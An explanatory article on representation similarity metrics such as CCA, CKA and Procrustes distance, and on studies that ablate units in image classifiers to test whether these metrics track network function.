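# Testing representation similarity metrics by ablating units in convolutional networks

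## Representations, similarity metrics and ablation

A representation similarity metric takes recordings of the activity in two neural networks, or in two layers of one network, and returns a number for how similar the recordings are. Ablation means silencing part of a trained network to see how much worse it performs. To test a metric with ablation, a researcher silences parts of an image classifier, measures how much the metric changes and how much accuracy drops, and checks whether the two changes are correlated.

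Each layer of an image classifier computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Two networks with the same architecture and training images end up with different activations if they start from different random weights, so comparing them number by number is of little use. Representation similarity metrics instead compare whole layers at once. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists studies that used these metrics to examine how networks learn, how width and depth affect them, and how supervised training differs from unsupervised training.

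If a metric gives two representations a score of 0.95, their activations are similar by that metric, but the two networks may not put the same pictures in the same classes. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the activations themselves, from functional similarity, which concerns the functions that produce and process them. People often conflate the two. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) ask what similar geometry implies about similar function and begin with the answer "Potentially, not very much", though most of their paper is about links that do hold.

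Theoretical results are mixed on whether representational similarity implies functional similarity. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and simulated nonlinear ones, and found that either kind of similarity can occur without the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that a strict enough form of representational similarity does imply functional similarity. If two representations are similar with respect to reconstructing the input, they are similar with respect to every task whose answer is a deterministic function of the input. A score of 0.95 on one of the common metrics is a much weaker condition, as a four-unit calculation will show.

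### Units, channels and the representation matrix

A unit is one element of a layer whose activation a researcher can record and silence. In a fully connected layer with 512 outputs, each output is a unit. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters and applies each of them at every position of the image. One filter might produce high values wherever there is a horizontal edge. Its outputs over all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel. A layer with 64 filters and an 8 × 8 grid has 64 channels and 4,096 positions in total. Some studies count each channel as a unit and others count each position, and the choice affects both what an ablation removes and what a metric compares.

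The representation of a layer is an $n \times p$ matrix $X$ with one row for each of $n$ input images and one column for each of $p$ units. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the activation of unit $j$ on image $i$. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, likewise define a unit as the list of its responses to a fixed set of images. They point out that listing its responses to every possible input would be impractical, and that they are interested in its responses to natural images anyway.

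Raghu and colleagues also describe two ways to lay out a convolutional layer as such a matrix. To compare two versions of the same layer, they make each channel a column and each position in each image a row. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the 64-channel layer above gives 640,000 rows and 64 columns. Positions do not correspond between layers at different depths, so for those comparisons each position in each channel becomes a column, which gives 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) uses a third layout, which first averages each channel over all its positions. Silencing one channel sets one column to zero in the first and third layouts, and 64 columns in the second.

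In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) note that a metric on the flattened layer treats a feature map with scrambled positions as equivalent to the original. To fix this, they propose a variant that allows only shifts of the whole map.

Researchers usually centre and normalise representation matrices before comparing them. Centring subtracts each column's mean, so that each unit's activations average zero over the images. Normalising divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, apply both steps before computing any score. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are two representations of the same images after both steps.

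### Ablation, the downstream network and linear probes

Ablation replaces the output of chosen units with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the trained network unchanged. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated single units in a small fully connected network and whole feature maps in convolutional networks, calling both "units". They left the weights unchanged and set activations to zero, after finding that using a unit's average activation instead did more damage.

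*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) silenced between 10 and 50 per cent of the units in one layer at a time in three image classifiers. Silencing a small share changed accuracy only marginally in all three networks, so the published results are for 50 per cent. For each layer, the study averaged the change in each class's accuracy over 100 random selections of units. Some classes lost the most accuracy when half the units in the last convolutional layer were silenced, while others lost about equally across the three convolutional layers.

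The downstream network consists of all the layers after the one under study. If $h$ is the network up to and including the studied layer and $g$ is the downstream network, the classifier computes $g(h(x))$ for an image $x$. Ablation replaces $h(x)$ with an altered version and leaves the trained $g$ unchanged, so any change in the output is the response of this particular $g$ to the missing activations. A functional change here means a change in those outputs or in the resulting accuracy.

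A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a representation to see what information a linear function can recover from it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained a probe on each layer of several CIFAR-10 classifiers of increasing depth. In the shallower networks, the probe's accuracy rose layer by layer. In a network eight times as deep as the original, it stopped rising less than halfway through, which suggested that the later layers were adding nothing.

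A probe measures decodability, which is how well a decoder trained for the purpose can recover a label from the representation. Decodability is usually of interest because, as Harvey and colleagues put it, the next layer can easily access whatever a linear function can extract from a layer. But the network may not use that information. For example, a probe might recover the colour of the background from a layer of a cat-and-dog classifier whose output does not depend on the background. Ablating the units that carry the colour would then lower the probe's accuracy on colour without changing the classifier's accuracy on cats and dogs.

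### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis, CCA, looks for a weighted combination of the units in $X$ and a weighted combination of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the images. Suppose one channel in the first network follows the amount of fur in a picture, while in the second network the same quantity is spread over three channels. CCA can find the combination of the three that matches the one. It then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that the new combinations are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and goes on until the smaller layer has no directions left:

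$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i, v_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\; Yv_i), \qquad Xw_i \perp Xw_j,\;\; Yv_i \perp Yv_j \;\text{ for } j < i.$$

Each $\rho_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The mean CCA similarity is their average,

$$\text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i,$$

with $p$ the number of units in the smaller layer.

Morcos and colleagues compute the $\rho_i$ as the singular values of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance between them. The inverse square roots rescale every direction to the same variance before the comparison, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary counts as much as one along which they vary a great deal.

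Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce this problem. SVCCA, from Raghu and colleagues, first reduces each layer to its directions of highest variance, usually enough to cover 99 per cent of the total, and then takes the mean CCA of what remains. PWCCA, from Morcos and colleagues' 2018 paper on canonical correlation, keeps all the directions but uses a weighted mean, $\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i / \sum_i \alpha_i$, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations in $X$. The motive was the same in both papers. Raghu and colleagues held that low-variance directions are mostly noise, and in one CIFAR-10 network they kept nearly the full accuracy with only 25 SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer.

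### Centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Centered kernel alignment, CKA, goes by way of the images instead of the units. Take the product $XX^{\top}$, a table with one row and one column per image. Its entry for images $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their activations, which is large when the layer treats the two pictures alike. The matrix $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the other network. If both tables have high values for pairs of trucks and low values for a truck next to a frog, the two layers organise the pictures in the same way, whatever their single units do. Kornblith and colleagues compare the tables entry by entry and rescale the result. With dot products as the measure of similarity, this is linear CKA:

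$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator, $\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$, equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two image-by-image tables, but is quicker to compute when there are more images than units. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of the principal directions of the two layers, which shows that linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the product of their variances. Directions of high variance therefore dominate the score.

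Procrustes distance starts from a picture of two clouds of points, one point per image, in a space with one axis per unit. Rotate or reflect one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other. What is left over is the distance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes it as ordinary Euclidean distance once rotations and reflections are out of the way. In symbols,

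$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 \;=\; \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For normalised matrices the first two terms are both 1, so the distance is $2 - 2\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$ and lies between 0 and 2. Unlike the CKA and CCA scores, it grows as the representations become less alike. The formula gives the squared distance. Klabunde and colleagues define the metric with a square root, while Ding and colleagues use the square, and the numbers in the worked example are squares too. When one layer has fewer units than the other, the usual fix is to add columns of zeros to it.

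Researchers in this field use the word "metric" loosely. A mathematical metric must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from $X$ to $Y$ cannot exceed the distance from $X$ to a third representation plus the distance from there to $Y$. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual measures based on CCA and CKA break the triangle inequality. This matters for clustering large collections of networks, because two networks could both be close to a third yet far from each other. Unsquared Procrustes distance obeys the inequality, as does the arccosine of mean CCA. PWCCA is not even symmetric, since its weights come from only one of the two layers.

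### Which changes leave the scores alone

Each of these metrics is unaffected by certain changes to the activations, so choosing a metric means choosing which changes to ignore. Mean CCA stays the same when $X$ becomes $XA$ for any invertible matrix $A$, so rotating the activations, shearing them, or multiplying one unit by a thousand does not change the score. Linear CKA stays the same under rotations and reflections, including any reordering of the units, and under uniform scaling, which multiplies all activations by the same positive number. Procrustes distance is unaffected by rotations and reflections by construction, but it is unaffected by uniform scaling only because the activations are normalised beforehand. On raw activations, doubling one layer's values changes the result.

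Raghu and colleagues argued for the wider class. A layer's activations $X$ usually pass straight into a linear step with weight matrix $W$. If the activations change to $XA$, the next layer can use $A^{-1}W$ in place of $W$, and the network computes the same function. The change from $X$ to $XA$ therefore seems not to matter, since the next layer can easily cancel it.

Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against metrics that ignore all invertible linear changes. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are images, such a metric gives the same score for every full-rank representation. Convolutional layers can easily be this large. For example, 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid make 65,536 units once flattened, more than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that fits the weights, learns along directions of large variance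 sooner than along directions of small variance, and networks with different random starting weights end up with similar large-variance directions. Scale therefore carries information, and a metric that discards it cannot distinguish networks that match only in their large-variance directions from networks that match only in their small-variance ones.

Neither side's argument quite covers ablation. The case for ignoring $A$ assumes that the next layer's weights adapt, but in an ablation experiment they stay fixed. Rotating one layer's activations in a trained classifier without changing the downstream network will most likely make accuracy collapse, yet CKA, Procrustes distance and mean CCA all report a perfect match between the original and rotated activations. Klabunde and colleagues give a similar example at the output layer, where each unit stands for a fixed class. If one network assigns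 all its probability to "cat" on every image and another assigns all of it to "dog", any metric that ignores the order of the units treats the two as equivalent.

### Rank correlation

To test whether a metric tracks a network's function, a researcher measures the change in the metric and the change in accuracy for each of many ablations. An ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely these points fit a straight line, but there is no reason to expect a linear relationship. CKA scores and Procrustes distances have different scales, and neither converts naturally to percentage points of accuracy. Rank correlation measures only whether the ablations that change the metric more also reduce accuracy more.

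Spearman's version replaces every value by its rank. With $m$ ablations and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of ablation $i$,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_s$ is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, suppose five invented ablations of an image classifier have Procrustes distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.20 and 0.40 and accuracy losses of 1, 0, 6, 4 and 30 points. The distances have ranks 1 to 5 and the losses have ranks 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the ablations and match for the fifth, so $\rho_s = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. When values tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and $\rho_s$ is computed as the ordinary correlation of the ranks.

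Rank correlation was already common in ablation work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varying settings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.914 between a network's robustness to progressively larger ablations and its accuracy on test images. Ding and colleagues observed that the metrics often disagree about real networks, and they score each metric by its rank correlation with a measured difference in function. They report both Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. Kendall's is the number of pairs of cases the two orders agree on, minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs. In the invented example, the orders agree on eight of the ten pairs of ablations, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

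### A layer with four units

In this hypothetical example, a layer has four units whose activations are uncorrelated across the images and have variances 8, 4, 2 and 1. The variances sum to 15 and their squares sum to 85. Let $X$ be the intact layer and $Y$ the same layer with one unit, of variance $v$, set to zero.

Since the units are uncorrelated, $X^{\top}X$ has the four variances on its diagonal, up to a common factor, and zeros elsewhere. $Y^{\top}Y$ and $Y^{\top}X$ are the same matrix with $v$ replaced by zero. In the formula for linear CKA the numerator is then $85 - v^2$ and the denominator $\sqrt{85}\,\sqrt{85 - v^2}$, so

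$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{85}}.$$

For Procrustes distance the nuclear norm is the sum of the surviving variances, $15 - v$, divided by the two Frobenius norms, $\sqrt{15}$ and $\sqrt{15 - v}$. That gives

$$\text{Procrustes distance} = 2 - 2\sqrt{1 - \frac{v}{15}}.$$

CCA finds three perfect correlations, one for each surviving unit, and nothing to match the dead one. The mean is 3/4 whichever unit goes.

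| Unit silenced | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance 8 | 0.497 | 0.634 | 0.75 |
| variance 4 | 0.901 | 0.287 | 0.75 |
| variance 2 | 0.976 | 0.138 | 0.75 |
| variance 1 | 0.994 | 0.068 | 0.75 |

CKA gives high-variance units so much weight because it depends on the squares of the variances. The highest-variance unit has 53 per cent of the variance but 75 per cent of the squared variance, while the lowest-variance unit has about 7 per cent of the variance and 1 per cent of the squared variance. Procrustes distance depends on the variances themselves, so it gives less weight to the high-variance units.

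Mean CCA is 3/4 if the silent unit counts as part of the layer. Without that unit, the average covers three perfectly correlated directions and rises to 1. SVCCA drops the unit automatically because it has no variance, so with the usual 99 per cent threshold it gives 1.0 for all four ablations, the same score as for an unchanged layer. PWCCA, with its directions taken along the units, gives 0.86 when the smallest unit is removed and 0.61 when the largest is removed.

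Suppose a downstream classifier tells cats from dogs with 90 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of each, using only the smallest unit, which has variance 1. It outputs "cat" if that unit is above a threshold and "dog" otherwise. Silencing the unit of variance 8 halves the CKA score but does not change the classifier's output. Silencing the unit of variance 1 leaves CKA at 0.994, well above the 0.95 that looked reassuring at the start, but the classifier then gives the same answer for every picture and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

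The four ablations reduce accuracy by 0, 0, 0 and 40 points, and the 40-point loss comes from the ablation that is the smallest change by both CKA and Procrustes distance. The Spearman correlation between distance and damage is −0.77 for both metrics. It is undefined for mean CCA because all its scores tie. If the downstream network depends on the largest unit instead, the same CKA and Procrustes scores correlate with damage at +0.77. $X$ and $Y$ are the same in both cases, and only the downstream weights differ, which none of the metrics takes as an input.

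Variance is a less reliable guide to a unit's importance than it seems, so a classifier that depends on its lowest-variance unit is less contrived than it may look. Many convolutional networks include batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its own standard deviation. After that step, and before any learned rescaling, the four units all have the same variance. Ablating any one of them then gives a CKA of 0.866 and a Procrustes distance of 0.268. The damage to the classifier is the same as before, because only the point at which the activations are recorded has changed.

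Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of similarity cannot be expected to correlate in general. They add that if two networks behave differently and the final classification layer cannot account for it, their representations must differ at some layer. The four-unit case is consistent with this, since a CKA of 0.994 is below 1, but the difference is very small for a classifier that has stopped working. How often trained networks behave this way cannot be worked out from the formulas alone, so it has to be tested by silencing real units and measuring both kinds of similarity.

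## Silencing single channels: the dispute over selective units, 2018 to 2020

The ablation studies of 2018 to 2020 examined single units, not similarity metrics. Researchers had looked for the images that most strongly activate each unit of an image classifier, and had found units that respond mainly to dog heads or to bicycle wheels. This suggested that the network uses these units to recognise dogs and bicycles, in which case silencing one of them should reduce accuracy.

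### Networks that memorise

In their 2018 paper on single directions, Morcos and colleagues used "single direction" to mean the activation of one unit or of one weighted combination of units. They worked with three networks. The first was a fully connected network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 64 to 512 channels in each layer. The largest was a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

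They silenced units one at a time, and also cumulatively. In a cumulative ablation, they silenced a growing share of the units in random order and plotted accuracy against that share, repeating this for ten different orders. The faster accuracy falls, the more the network depends on small groups of units.

Morcos and colleagues made networks memorise by shuffling the labels of some training images, so that a picture of a truck might be labelled "frog". A network can only learn such labels one by one and cannot predict them for new pictures, so the experiment measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started close to 100 per cent. On all three datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. Morcos and colleagues suggested that memorising uses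 more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be necessary. They found the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they added random noise to all units at once.

The pattern also held without shuffled labels. In a set of 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, only the starting weights, image order and learning rate varied. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In a network trained on MNIST, robustness to ablation began to decline when training and test error started to diverge.

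Dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step, gave limited protection against ablation. Networks trained on MNIST with 10, 20 or 30 per cent dropout lost little accuracy until the ablated share exceeded the share dropped in training. Beyond that, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues explain that a network with enough capacity can copy information into just enough units to survive the dropout used in training. Batch normalisation had a broader effect, making convolutional networks consistently more robust to cumulative ablation.

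### The class selectivity index

To find out whether selective units matter more than others, Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. A channel's activation on an image is its average over all positions. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A channel that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes scores 0.5.

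The index misses units that carry information about several classes. A channel that averages 3 on five classes and 1 on the other five separates the two halves of the dataset but scores only 0.23. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The results were broadly similar, except that batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of channels and raised their mutual information with the class.

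A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from silencing it, measured as the increase in the network's loss on test images. In the MNIST network, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so silencing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, silencing selective channels did no more damage than silencing unselective ones.

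Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could give a misleading picture of the network. They tested only selectivity for classes, and left open whether the same is true of selectivity for simpler features such as edges.

### Damage to single classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a large drop in one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) silenced channels one at a time and measured accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012, and the deeper ResNet18. They trained each network on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

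One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The validation set had 73,000 pictures, 200 of each scene, so these two drops equal 46 and 30 pictures. Together they make up about 0.1 per cent of the set, roughly half of the overall loss.

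Another channel responded to waterfalls, and silencing it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the channels in that layer, silencing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but silencing any single channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Slight gains in some classes offset part of the losses in others.

The arithmetic explains why both papers can be right. With equal numbers of pictures in each class, the overall loss is the average of the class losses,

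$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\Delta_c$ the loss of accuracy on class $c$. With 365 classes, even a fall from 100 per cent to zero on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. When Zhou and colleagues scored overall accuracy, more selective channels did less damage, as Morcos and colleagues had reported. When they scored only the worst-hit class, more selective channels did more damage.

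The largest of 365 losses will exceed the average whatever is silenced, so the comparison needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of channels instead of a single one. The worst-hit class lost less this way than when they silenced real channels. The damage is therefore concentrated along the channels themselves. CKA and Procrustes distance cannot detect this because they treat a rotated layer as identical to the original.

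They also built a group of channels for each class, at each step adding the channel whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Averaged over the classes, silencing five channels lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40. Silencing random groups of the same size made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that a class can depend on a small group of channels, but because the procedure picks channels by the effect of removing them, it cannot show that selectivity would have identified them.

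In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested how well a channel's properties predict which class loses the most accuracy when that channel is silenced. They trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on those of two others. Given only each channel's selectivity for every class, the classifier was right for 38 per cent of channels, which is high for a choice among 365 classes, though it was still wrong for most.

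Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the original paper, replied in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that the relationship was real but weak. They reported a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest class loss, which would account for about 5 per cent of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant even when each class was scored separately. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since both sides can accept that a selective channel may be essential to a class without treating its selectivity as sufficient evidence.

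The training method also affects how concentrated the damage is. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation and dropout reduced the largest class losses. Dropout in AlexNet's last convolutional layer spread information about each class over many channels in that layer, but the largest class losses in the layer below increased.

### Removing up to half a layer

Silencing one channel removes little from a layer with hundreds of them. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* randomly ablated up to half of one layer in each of three classifiers. The classifiers shared an architecture of three convolutional layers with 64 channels each and two fully connected layers with 512 units each. Before ablation, the classifier trained on MNIST had an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, the one trained on cursive Japanese characters 95.3 per cent, and the one trained on small pictures of clothing 91.2 per cent.

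Silencing half a layer reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others. In the digit network, sevens lost the most accuracy and threes the least, although the two digits are about equally easy to separate in the original images. In one ablation of the first convolutional layer of the Japanese-character network, accuracy fell by 30.9 points on one class and by 0.4 on another. The rank correlations between a class's original error and its loss of accuracy were 0.6, 0.48 and 0.26 in the three networks. With only ten classes in each network, none of these correlations was statistically significant.

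To see how ablation changed the representations, the study also projected each layer's activations onto a two-dimensional map and counted how many of each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. After half the first layer of the Japanese-character network was silenced, the network began to misclassify images, but this measure of class separation stayed largely unchanged in the following layers and clearly worsened only in the output layer. A two-dimensional map discards most of a layer's activity, so the activations may have changed in ways the map didn't show.

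Random selection also has a drawback, because an average over 100 random halves describes the layer as a whole and gives little information about any particular unit.

### Ranking units within a layer

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argued that silencing a single unit often has a negligible effect because most networks have more units than they need. They ranked units by their mutual information with the class, by how much their activations varied, and by a measure of selectivity that compares a unit's activations on one class with its activations on all images. They then silenced units cumulatively, starting with either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked. If a ranking reflects importance, silencing the lowest-ranked units first should do less damage than silencing units at random.

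All their networks were fully connected, and they averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. The informative units seemed to matter less by this test, much as Morcos and colleagues had found.

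Within a single layer, the result reversed. In networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, silencing the units with the most mutual information or selectivity generally did the most damage. Amjad and colleagues identified the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Individual units in the second layer carry more information about the class than those in the first, but many duplicate one another, whereas every later unit depends on the first-layer units.

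An invented example with four units shows how this happens. Two units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and silencing them individually lowers accuracy by 10 and 14 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and silencing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, silencing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, so the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is 1, but across all four units it is −0.6.

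This does not fully explain the earlier result. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlations within each layer of their convolutional networks, and found them negative in the early layers and absent in the later ones. Batch normalisation may account for some of the difference. The networks Morcos and colleagues tested generally used it, and when Amjad and colleagues added it to their own, the rankings no longer clearly predicted damage. Results were also inconclusive for networks with sigmoid activations, which limit every value to between 0 and 1.

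In the CIFAR-10 networks, the effect of silencing units depended strongly on how many were silenced. Only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Silencing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while silencing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, which had 500 units, the 100 highest-ranked units were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to silence about the top 250 before the network stopped working. Many of those 250 evidently carried the same information, so losing any one of them would not have noticeably changed the network's accuracy.

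A ranking of single units can also place important units too low. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units where the class is "A" if exactly one is on and "B" otherwise. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, so both would come last in the ranking, but together they determine the class.

In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) proposed that selective channels in early layers matter little because other channels can replace them. For each channel, they generated an image that excited it strongly, then counted how many other channels in the layer responded to that image more strongly than the channel itself did. In a small CIFAR-10 network, selective channels had more of these potential substitutes, especially in the early layers. This pattern did not appear in a network trained on ImageNet,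 so the explanation remains tentative.

### Training against selectivity

However carefully a researcher picks the units, ablation starts from a network whose weights formed while those units were present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that it therefore cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss that the network minimises:

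$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the channels of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

They trained 20 networks at each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an $\alpha$ of −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at an $\alpha$ of 5, ResNet18's accuracy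 was only about 25 per cent.

A network might lower the penalty without losing selectivity, by spreading it over combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked this with CCA, which is unaffected by any invertible linear mixing of the units. If the penalty had only remixed the channels, penalised and ordinary networks should have been as similar by CCA as two penalised networks were. They were less similar, except under the weakest penalty in ResNet18. Leavitt and Morcos also tested this more directly by searching for the combination of channels with the highest selectivity. This combination also became less selective as the penalty increased. Its selectivity hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, so the class information may have moved into combinations of channels close to the output.

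These results show that a network can classify well with little selectivity in its single channels, but not that a network trained in the ordinary way can do without the selective channels it has. In the penalised networks every weight could adapt during training, whereas the AlexNet with the silenced bed channel kept weights that relied on it. Ablation is therefore better suited than training with a penalty to judging a similarity metric on a finished network.

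Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described a stricter ablation test. If the network relies on units selective for curves, silencing them should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also proposed silencing combinations of units that represent curves to see whether this reduces accuracy more. Zhou and colleagues had measured accuracy separately for each class, but they silenced random combinations of units.

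Anyone who uses ablation to test a similarity metric has to decide which units to silence, how many, and which output to score. Pooling units from several layers can reverse a correlation. When units are silenced one at a time, the overall accuracies may differ so little that their order depends on a few dozen images. The choice of output can also change the result of the test. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, silencing the more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. With the same ablations, a metric that changed most when selective channels were silenced would therefore fail a test based on overall accuracy and pass one based on the worst-hit class.

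## The first functional tests of similarity metrics, 2019 to 2021

While the dispute over selective units went on, researchers who designed similarity metrics had no measurement of function to check the metrics against, and mostly tested whether a metric gave high scores to networks that ought to be similar. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt instead compared the scores with measured differences in what the representations and networks could do.

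### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a "sanity check" in 2019. Train two networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, pick a layer in the first, and find the layer in the second that scores as most similar to it. The best match should be the layer at the same position. For networks with $L$ layers, the success rate of a metric $s$ is

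$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{(a,b)}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j\, s(X_i^{a}, X_j^{b}) = i\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of ordered pairs of networks, $X_i^{a}$ is the representation at layer $i$ of network $a$, and the bracket counts 1 if the best match is layer $i$ and 0 otherwise.

They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers. Excluding the output layer left nine candidate layers, so guessing would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

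| Metric | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Mean CCA did worse than guessing, so it must have favoured particular wrong layers. Averaging the squared correlations instead raised CCA's score to 10.6 per cent and SVCCA's to 15.1. The numerator of linear CKA alone reached only 22.2 per cent, which means much of CKA's success came from its normalisation.

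The gap between the metrics depended on the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. All the metrics did far better than chance, and mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points where activations could be recorded. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran the check on ten ResNet18 image classifiers, each with eight blocks of layers. Linear CKA identified the right block 96 per cent of the time, Procrustes distance 19 per cent and PWCCA 12.5 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. On small vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images, even CKA was right only 35 per cent of the time.

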